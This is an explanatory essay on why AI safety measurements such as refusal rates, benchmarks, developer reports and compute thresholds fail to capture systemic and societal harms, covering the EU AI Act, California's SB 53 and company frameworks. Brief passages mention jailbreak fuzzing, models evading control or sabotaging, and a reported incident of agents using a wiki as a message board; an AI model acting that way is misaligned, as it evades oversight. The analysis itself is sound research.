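# Why AI safety measurements miss systemic and societal harms

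## Proxies, harms and systemic impacts: the basic ideas

AI safety measurement means testing AI models for behaviour and abilities that could lead to harm. Much of this testing happens before a model's release, and much of it involves giving the model a fixed set of requests and scoring its replies. Developers publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and auditors and regulators use the same kind of evidence.

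For example, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of a wide range of test requests that broke the company's usage policy, meaning that it refused them or otherwise handled them safely. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives that model's figure as 97.84%. These rates alone don't establish how much harm the models will do in the world.

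In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis asks two questions about AI evaluations that she learned to ask of laboratory papers: what was actually measured, and what claims does that support? Batalis is a biochemist who writes with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Her example is the capital of Laos. Someone who cannot name it unprompted may still pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome, and a multiple-choice test measures only whether they can pick it. Her point holds even for well-designed tests, which can give sound results that do not support the broader claims people want to base on them.

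Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless single replies to English requests on topics that Anthropic's own policy covers. The result supports the claim that the model seldom gives a harmful single reply to such requests. Claims about long conversations, other languages or injuries to people need further evidence. The system tested can also differ from the one people use. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt (text that precedes every conversation) contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. Anthropic found the same for Mythos 5.1. A test without the system prompt would overstate the problem for claude.ai users, and a test on claude.ai would understate it for customers who build on the model without one.

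### From a score to a harm

A refusal rate is a proxy, something people measure because it is easier to observe than what they care about. The abstract property a test is meant to capture, in this case harmfulness, is its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one such test, adds the condition that a real construct must underlie the score and drive the responses to the individual items. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's responses. The scorer, which turns a response into a verdict, is often another AI model with a rubric.

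Harm is actual damage to people, institutions or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, lists what makes an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. None of these is a model output. The same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A refusal rate is the share of test prompts that a model refuses. It doesn't measure the probability of harm, and it doesn't measure severity because it gives a trivial lapse the same weight as a catastrophic one.

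Exposure is how many people encounter a given model behaviour, and how often. A systemic impact is an effect on institutions, markets, culture or a population that arises from widespread use. Inferring a systemic harm from a benchmark result takes several steps, and each can fail separately.

| Stage | What an observer can record | Why the next stage does not simply follow |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The requests that testers chose | The scorer may apply a different idea of harm from the one behind the items |
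| Scored responses | The share of replies that pass | Real users phrase things differently, persist for many turns and write in other languages |
| Model behaviour in use | The replies that users receive | Some users ignore a reply, and some already had the information |
| What people do | Beliefs, decisions and acts after a reply | An effect on one person gives no count of persons |
| How many are affected | Exposure across a population | Adding up individuals leaves out what happens between them |
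| Collective and slow effects | Changes in institutions, markets, skills and culture | |

A proxy is remote from a harm when many unmeasured links lie between the two. The same proxy can be close to one harm and remote from another. For example, a count of insults in a model's replies is close to the distress of a user who reads them, but remote from any decline in the civility of public debate.

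Benchmark scores measure harm only indirectly, so they can overstate or understate it. A score overstates harm if the failing reply only repeats what any library holds to a reader who was merely curious. Understatement is harder to spot, because some harms come from replies that would pass every refusal benchmark. For example, if millions of people draft their essays with the same few systems, the essays may grow alike even though no single reply is at fault.

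Evidence about any one link brings the proxy closer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, worked an example with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On a benchmark called AIR 2024 the model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. The researchers multiplied the share that got through by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

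estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of such requests

For self-harm this gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries. For hate and toxicity it gives 0.049 × 0.0014, or about one in 15,000. The refusal rates are less than three points apart, yet the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of six. The calculation assumes that the model fails to refuse real requests as often as test prompts, which nobody checked, and it doesn't cover what happens after the model replies. It also leaves out severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal teenager may well do more harm than six slurs.

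Yu and colleagues describe the general problem as a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Benchmark designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of scenarios, then reduce the model's behaviour in those scenarios to a number. Nobody has established what a given change in that number means outside the test, so when a model's toxicity score drops from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm may have halved or hardly changed.

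### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) divide the same subject into broader categories. They draw on system safety, an engineering approach that traces accidents to interactions among machines, people and organisations as well as to failures of single parts. They sort evaluations into three layers, according to what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components in isolation. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or encounter its output. The systemic impact layer covers the society, economy and natural environment in which the system operates.

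Their main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure how often a system produces false statements. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, does this with open-ended questions that invite false answers a model may have picked up from human writing. But factual accuracy is a poor proxy for how likely an output is to mislead people. A synthetic video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody, while a real photograph with a false caption can fool many people. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want capability tests to cover credibility and social relevance as well, since a convincing fake of a protest can do more damage in the weeks before an election.

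Whether synthetic content deceives anyone depends on who sees it, in what setting, and whether it is labelled as synthetic. Measuring this requires experiments with people, in which researchers ask participants to tell real content from synthetic, or compare their beliefs before and after exposure. These experiments can reveal effects that no test of the model would. For example, some studies suggest that a warning label on one false item makes people more willing to believe unlabelled items. A labelling tool could therefore work as designed and still leave some readers worse informed, although Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers have yet to test this properly for generative AI.

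At the systemic impact layer, the concern is public trust and the quality of shared knowledge. Both depend on factors outside the model, such as how people share news and how strong fact-checking institutions are. Researchers can track trust across a population or count the synthetic material in circulation. One study cited by Weidinger and colleagues compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. Researchers can forecast systemic effects before a system's release, but they can't measure them until later because the effects need wide adoption and time to appear.

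In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as fact, and the US stock market briefly fell. This case involved all three layers within a day, yet a test of factual accuracy would classify the image the same way as the diving cat.

Evaluators can work at all three layers at once, and Weidinger and colleagues rank none above the others. A result at one layer may be an early sign of a result at the next. For example, if a system works worse for some groups of users, those groups may also benefit less from it. But the framework has no rule for converting an accuracy score into a number of deceived readers, or that number into a loss of public trust. The finer links of the chain have to supply those conversions.

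### Four levels of measurement

A score also has to measure the right thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, approach this with methods from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Harmfulness can't be observed directly either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that testers often have no objective label to check against and must infer harmfulness from signs such as compliance with a malicious request or usable detail.

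Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word. For harmfulness, this includes slurs, weapon recipes, reckless medical advice, leaks of private data and much that people dispute. The systematized concept is a narrower, explicit definition that states which observable signs count. The measurement instruments are the practical tools, such as annotation guidelines, a judge model with its rubric, and a rule for adding up the results. The measurements are the resulting values, such as "unsafe" for one reply or 98.76% for a whole set.

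Their worked example illustrates the steps with text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then uses the research literature to list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and defines the amount of demeaning text in an output as the number of times these patterns occur. The evaluator turns to annotators and their instructions only after that. Because the definition is written out, people who know nothing about machine learning can object to it. They might notice that the list omits common slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

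AI researchers, Wallach and colleagues argue, often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied show what can follow. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so they begin in roughly the same place. Their scorers then set different bars:

- HarmEval: the response raises an ethical concern.
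- HEx-PHI: the response complies with a policy-violating request, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- JailbreakBench: the response contains specific harmful details.
- StrongREJECT: the response is not a refusal, and is specific and convincing.
- ForbiddenQuestions: the response provides some level of answer.

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the model replies with a general account of how such emails work. Under the ForbiddenQuestions rule, that reply is unsafe because the model answered, but under the JailbreakBench rule it is probably safe. The two rules define harm differently, which a reader cannot tell from the final percentages alone.

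Wallach and colleagues set out seven kinds of validity, each a different source of evidence about whether a measurement captures what its name suggests. Face validity, the least demanding, means that the test looks reasonable to an informed person. Content validity means that the test covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes that fell short of this by including the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other trusted measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that it does not simply follow measures of something different. For example, if a harmfulness score rises and falls with rudeness, it may be measuring rudeness instead.

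Hypothesis validity is how well scores agree with what researchers already know. If a test rated models as safer after someone had deliberately removed their safety training, the test would probably be at fault. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts something observable outside the test, such as how many complaints users file after release. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. For example, a developer who uses a demeaning-text score to decide what to suppress might also block replies to members of the groups that such text demeans when they ask for help writing about their own lives.

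*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, pairs predictive validity with ecological validity (whether a result supports claims about behaviour in deployment). It also separates validity from reliability, since a benchmark can return the same score on every run while leaving out half of what it is meant to measure.

Predictive and ecological validity matter most for judging harm to society. A benchmark could look reasonable, cover its concept and agree with similar benchmarks, and so measure the harmfulness of replies very well. But harmfulness in this sense is a property of text, and the other kinds of validity don't establish how much damage follows from the text, which is an empirical question.

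### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The phrase "systemic risk" has two different established meanings in AI policy. One is a legal term in the AI Act. Article 3, in the European Commission's text, defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act has separate legal tests for deciding which models fall under the term.

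The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that arise from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. According to its glossary, these risks come from changes to human behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities", and the EU defines the term differently.

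The two meanings can classify the same danger differently. If an advanced model gave someone the decisive help in making a biological weapon, the danger would fit the EU sense, but Bengio and colleagues class it as malicious use. The systemic risks they discuss at length are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form and act on their own beliefs and goals. If thousands of firms adopted a cheap, middling model and then stopped hiring junior staff, that would be a systemic impact, and a systemic risk in Bengio and colleagues' sense. It would fit the EU sense poorly, because the model has no high-impact capabilities. Tests of what the most advanced models can do are a natural starting point for assessing systemic risk in the EU sense, but they would not detect this fall in hiring.

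## What current AI safety assessments measure

Most published tests of AI safety examine a model on its own, and few could detect a fall in junior hiring or a loss of public trust. Researchers have shown this by collecting hundreds of evaluations and sorting them by subject and method. Different collections cover evaluations of generative AI up to 2023, safety benchmarks, the reports that developers publish with new models, and measures from computing research.

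### Tests of the model alone

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. The Google DeepMind team searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the technical documents of major models, and asked other researchers for any evaluations they had missed. They included both sets of test inputs with a metric and methods such as user studies, provided someone had applied them to a generative AI system. They labelled each evaluation by the kind of output it tested, the area of risk and the layer it assessed (capability, human interaction or systemic impact).

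They found that most evaluations tested only text. Four tested audio, and none tested video. Few dealt with human autonomy, malicious use, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Coverage was narrow even for harms with many evaluations. Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% measured bias by how occupations were associated with two genders, while age, religion, disability, nationality and social class received little attention.

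Most evaluations examined a model's outputs in isolation. In an earlier version of the review, which Weidinger and colleagues closed in October 2023, 85.6% of the evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact, according to *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023).

These figures describe the field three years ago and count every evaluation equally, though one good study of a labour market may reveal more about society than fifty bias tests. They also exclude studies of automation in general unless their authors applied them to generative AI. Still, these limitations cannot fully explain such a large imbalance. Rauh and colleagues found that systemic evaluations were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms than for other risks, but that area had few evaluations of any kind.

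### Known risks, single replies, pass or fail

A more recent review covers benchmarks only. Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks with a grid that risk managers name after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. It classifies a risk by whether people are aware of it and whether they understand it from evidence. The benchmarks fell into four very unequal groups:

- **Known and understood (170 benchmarks).** These test for documented problems with prepared prompts, such as a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).
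- **Anticipated but poorly understood (33).** These search for new forms of an expected problem. GPTFuzz, for example, keeps altering jailbreak prompts to find ones that work.
- **Documented but neglected (5).** These bring in problems that specialists know from elsewhere in machine learning, such as the way a model's performance drops when its inputs differ from its training data.
- **Unforeseen (2).** These use methods open enough to reveal behaviour that nobody had predicted. One of them, LLMArena, lets several models interact, and it exposed herding, in which models follow one another.

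This imbalance arises partly because benchmarks tend to rely on fixed items, which allow fair comparisons between models but can be written only after somebody has thought of the risk. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed, predefined data. Rauh and colleagues made the related point that tests that leave out the context of use can measure only what their designers anticipated.

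The grid doesn't separate individual harms from societal ones. A test for insults and a test for effects on wages could both belong in the first group, so we can't tell from the figure of 170 how many benchmarks concern society. The form of the tests is a better guide to that.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on a pass/fail rate, and 143 (68%) use isolated exchanges of one request and one reply. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. In 14 of these, the levels have a principled basis, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. In the other 22, the levels rely on the designers' judgement or on labels from an AI model, or have no stated basis.

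Each of these choices removes information needed to estimate societal harm. A pass rate can contribute to a rough estimate of how often failures occur, as in Yu and colleagues' calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, but it doesn't measure how severe they are. A single-turn test can't show a user coming to rely on a model over several months. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), longer tests are scarce and mostly assume a user with malicious intent. Tests that make this assumption would miss someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening and gradually stops asking friends.

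Yu and colleagues' percentages apply only to benchmarks, not to safety assessment as a whole. Their search required the word "benchmark" in a paper's title or abstract, which would exclude many experiments with users and most economic studies. They chose the sample to find every kind of practice rather than to estimate exact proportions. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to confirm this. They describe their counts as indicative. The counts clearly show that known risks dominate, but a difference as small as five benchmarks versus two means little.

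### What developers report

Researchers can publish a benchmark that no developer ever uses. To find out what is publicly reported about actual models, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly third-party studies and leaderboards (*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2026).

Sixteen volunteers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation of the topic, and 1 if it mentioned one vaguely, such as by stating that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result but explained little of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context. A 1 was easier to earn for environmental and financial costs, where stating the type of chip or the running time was enough. When two volunteers scored the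 same item, they gave the same score 85% of the time.

Developers' evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and third parties' scored 2.64. This gap exaggerates how much worse developers' evaluations are, because the two averages handle missing topics differently. Each developer release report received seven scores, including a zero for every topic it left out. Third-party sources seem to have been scored only on the topics they covered, since the data contain no third-party scores for moderation labour, the work of people who label data and screen content.

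Reuel and colleagues' tables allow a fairer comparison. The 1,302 scores from the 186 release reports averaged about 0.56, and 873 of them were zeros. (The figure of 0.77 also includes developers' later reports, which tend to be fuller.) When a release report covered a topic, the average score was about 1.7. Third parties still gave more detail, but much of the gap comes from topics that developers left out altogether.

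The next table shows the share of release reports that scored above zero on each topic and the average scores for the last two quarters in the data.

| Topic | Release reports covering it | Average score, April–June 2025 (22 models) | Average score, July–September 2025 (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.55 | 1.36 |
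| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All seven topics | | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Sensitive content is the most widely covered topic and the closest to what a refusal rate measures. Only 15 of the 186 reports mention moderation labour, and outsiders can do little to fill that gap because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Google's release reports had an average score of 1.30, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, while xAI's scored zero on every topic.

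The average score for reporting on the environment fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 figure covers only four models, and the mix of developers changed over the period, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. For example, Meta published detailed bias evaluations for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, while its most recent release in the sample had only vague mentions of bias.

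The overall average recovered from 0.28 to 0.66 in the third quarter of 2025. The largest gains were in sensitive content, bias and privacy. The environmental score fell further, and the score for moderation labour stayed at zero. With only 11 models in that quarter, a few companies could account for the whole rise. Reuel and colleagues finished collecting reports in October 2025, so their data can't show whether the recovery lasted into 2026.

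Some results are published too late to be useful. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model's release, when many customers had already chosen it.

Reuel and colleagues judged only whether a report contained an evaluation and how fully it described that evaluation. They did not judge the evaluation's quality, so a precise account of a poor test could still earn a 3. Their seven topics also left out tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer with a low score may have done a great deal of other safety testing.

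More importantly for societal harm, they deliberately excluded effects on people and society. The classification they used separates what evaluators can assess in a model before deployment from its later effects, including changes in trust, inequality, employment and the concentration of authority. They scored only the first, reasoning that developers control it and can often assess it without knowing how customers will use the model. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven topics without publishing anything about whether its model had affected hiring.

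### How measures relate to harms

An evaluation can nominally address a societal problem but measure something far removed from it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) examined this gap in 791 measures meant to show whether AI systems respect ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The measures came from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and August 2023.

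The terms "attribute", "criterion" and "hazard" come from system safety. An attribute is an observable property of some part of a system, and a criterion is the limit beyond which its value becomes unacceptable. A hazard is the condition that results when an attribute goes beyond that limit, and it may lead to harm. For example, the HONEST score, which is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, measures only an attribute, the offensiveness of the output. The hazard is that users will be exposed to that output, and the harm is what they suffer from reading it.

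Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm users experienced. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while 25% assessed how users interact with the output. Only 27% came with a stated criterion. Without one, a reader has no guidance on whether a rise in a score from 0.2 to 0.3 is cause for concern.

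Rismani and colleagues assigned 205 of the 791 measures (26%) to harms to social systems, which appears to be better coverage of societal harm than in the DeepMind review. But all 205 concern either a loss of information or damage to the environment, and none concerns cultural, socioeconomic or political harm. Most come from transparency research and assess, for example, whether users understand how a system reached its decision.

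None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, although a few on environmental harm tracked energy use or emissions during training and deployment.

Rismani and colleagues searched the computing literature, so they would have missed measures from economics, sociology or political science. Their sample also consists largely of single-purpose systems, not general chatbots. Their result means that the field that builds and tests AI systems had developed almost no measures of its own for AI's effects on wages or elections, which doesn't rule out that other fields can measure them.

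### Why developers choose these measures

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the gaps: five at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two in universities and one at a civil society organisation. Several described reputation as a strong influence. One of the academics said that companies focus on toxicity because it is part of their models of corporate risk, and that bias and unequal performance are less closely linked to reputation. An interviewee at a company said that sensitive content was also better understood and easier to measure than the other topics.

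Reputational risk is a poor guide to societal harm. A newspaper can publish a screenshot of an offensive reply with the product's name on it. If thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer trainees because of AI, no single incident shows the harm, and no single developer will be held responsible. A company that tests for what could embarrass it will therefore put much more work into offensive replies than into effects like the drop in hiring.

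The same concern can also discourage publication. One company interviewee called the environment a touchy subject and said firms "don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing. Another said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". That interviewee also said evaluations often go ahead only when they help sell the product or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

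Interviewees also mentioned cost and a lack of methods. One said there were no meaningful evaluations for most of the topics and designing new ones took a very long time. Another pointed to a shortage of research staff. Even a measurement that sounds simple, such as a model's environmental impact, can be difficult because the developer needs to know where its data centres are, and some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose the locations.

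But cost and a lack of methods can't explain the whole pattern. Developers used to report their environmental impact in some detail, so at least some of them knew how. Universities and non-profits, which usually have less money, scored 1.50 and 1.33 on the topic, against 0.59 for industry. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers stopped reporting environmental impact because their incentives changed. They attribute the missing information on privacy and moderation labour to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is more convincing for privacy than for labour, since a company doesn't need new methods to publish how many people it employed to label data, in which countries and at what pay.

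The interviews are weaker evidence than the scores. Reuel and colleagues found the interviewees through their own contacts and then through referrals, and seven of the ten were in the United States. The interview guide also included an instruction to show the charts of reporting trends before asking for an explanation, so the answers are informed opinions about a pattern the interviewees had just seen.

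Rismani and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that convenience, precedent and the availability of tools also often determine which measures people use. Rauh and colleagues give the example of Winogender and WinoBias, which began as tests of whether a language model could work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers adopted them as general tests of social bias because they also show how strongly a model links occupations with gender. The same idea then shaped the bias tests for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and other researchers built new tests for images around gender and occupation. Testing for links between gender and occupation became a standard way to measure discrimination, and other forms of discrimination went unmeasured.

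Outside researchers have no product to protect, but as Rauh and colleagues point out, their limited access also favours tests of outputs. Anyone can send requests to a commercial model through its programming interface and score the replies, while the training data and safety filters are usually secret.

Weidinger and Isaac argue that AI developers are well placed to test what their systems can do, while outside groups are better placed to assess effects on society, the economy and the environment. An AI company cannot survey wages across a whole country, and few people would trust it to assess its own effect on them. But outside groups depend on information that only developers have. Reuel and colleagues found that independent work on environmental impact needs information such as the amount of computing used, which developers now seldom publish in any detail.

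## How laws and company frameworks turn measurements into thresholds

A threshold is a measured value at which a law or company policy requires action. The EU and California both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models get extra scrutiny. Companies mostly use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In both cases the measurement is a proxy, and a harm it doesn't track may not trigger any duty to act.

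### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (EU sense). They must test the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as one multiplication). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception.

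A common rule of thumb gives the compute of the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns them from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Llama 3.3 70B, released that December, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24. Meta advertised the smaller model as performing about as well as the larger one on text tasks, but on this estimate only the larger one exceeds the threshold.

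Compute still has advantages as a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training starts and without interpreting a model's replies, and among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute have generally been more capable. In a recital (an explanatory passage that precedes a law's articles), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's legislators call compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and say that the threshold should change as technology does. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed three developments that make compute a less reliable proxy: more efficient training, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning. A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time because growing budgets push unremarkable models above it, while efficient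 models below it become more capable.

Compute is a much weaker predictor of harm to society, because it doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. The Act partly addresses this. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, it weighs the factors in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. These include the number of users as well as parameters, data and compute. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

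This is a crude measure of exposure. It could bring a cheap but widely adopted model to the Commission's attention. Even so, a fall in junior hiring caused by such a model would fit poorly within the definition of systemic risk (EU sense) in Article 3(65).

### The Code of Practice and its four required risks

Once a model is in the class, its developer has to decide which risks to assess. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

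According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code requires signatories to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Every signatory must assess a far shorter list of risks. CSET names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

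For everything else, the developer makes the first judgement. It could consider its model's effect on public debate, conclude that this is not a systemic risk in the EU sense, and stop there unless the Commission's AI Office objected.

The required method favours the same kinds of risk. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories set measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the required four, a signatory may choose another criterion for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore assess lost trust in the news, but it would have to invent the criterion itself.

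On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (EU sense). More than 30 developers received them, Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said one set of questions covered safety and security and the other covered copyright and transparency.

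The other early steps also concerned the most advanced models. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's timeline, which ends that day, includes no fines or recalls.

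Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was true of the rules for general-purpose models but not of the whole law. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses cover, for example, software that screens job applicants, so they come closer to everyday social harm. Cornelißen notes that the EU has postponed those rules to 2027 and 2028.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Large developers of models above that threshold must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

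The law defines catastrophic risk by counting. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and the harm must arise from a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
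- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Very few societal effects could meet all of these conditions. A fall in junior hiring meets none of them because lost wages are not damaged property, no single incident caused the loss, and no model has attacked anyone or escaped control. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in many vulnerable users, the deaths could exceed 50 in total, but each would probably be a separate incident and none would fit the three forms. The false image of an explosion at the Pentagon did its damage within minutes, including a brief fall in share prices. Even if that fall counted as lost property, an image generator that makes a picture on request has not committed a crime unsupervised or evaded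 anyone's control.

Some harms to society would meet the definition. If a model shut down a region's power grid on its own, hospital patients could die and the losses could pass $1 billion. An engineered epidemic would kill people and disrupt schools, trade and government. Both are sudden disasters with a traceable cause. Harm that builds up from millions of small effects falls outside the definition, however large the total.

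Although SB 53 defines catastrophe narrowly, a state can address other harms in other laws. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that US state legislatures have concentrated on more targeted rules for chatbots and automated decisions. But those rules don't require developers to assess their most advanced models for gradual effects on society.

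### What triggers a company's threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published their own frameworks before these laws took effect. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company cannot release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California and EU requirements.

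| Framework | Risks with thresholds | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | A model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | A model that automates whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
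| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | A model that gives people with basic technical training significant help in making such a weapon |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, early work on misaligned models | A model that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result |

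These descriptions need tests to go with them, and the Frontier Governance Framework openly calls its tests proxies. Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs a set of evaluations, having chosen in advance the performance levels that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Some results can help rule this out, though how far any such test can rule out danger is disputed, and a high score doesn't prove that the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI therefore adds evidence from outside evaluations and from experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour before making an overall judgement. In some cases it has treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was below it.

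The thresholds describe what a model can do or help a person do. The number of people who get hurt also depends on how many attackers there are, what else they need, and how well others defend themselves. OpenAI acknowledges part of this for nuclear weapons, where building a bomb also requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge.

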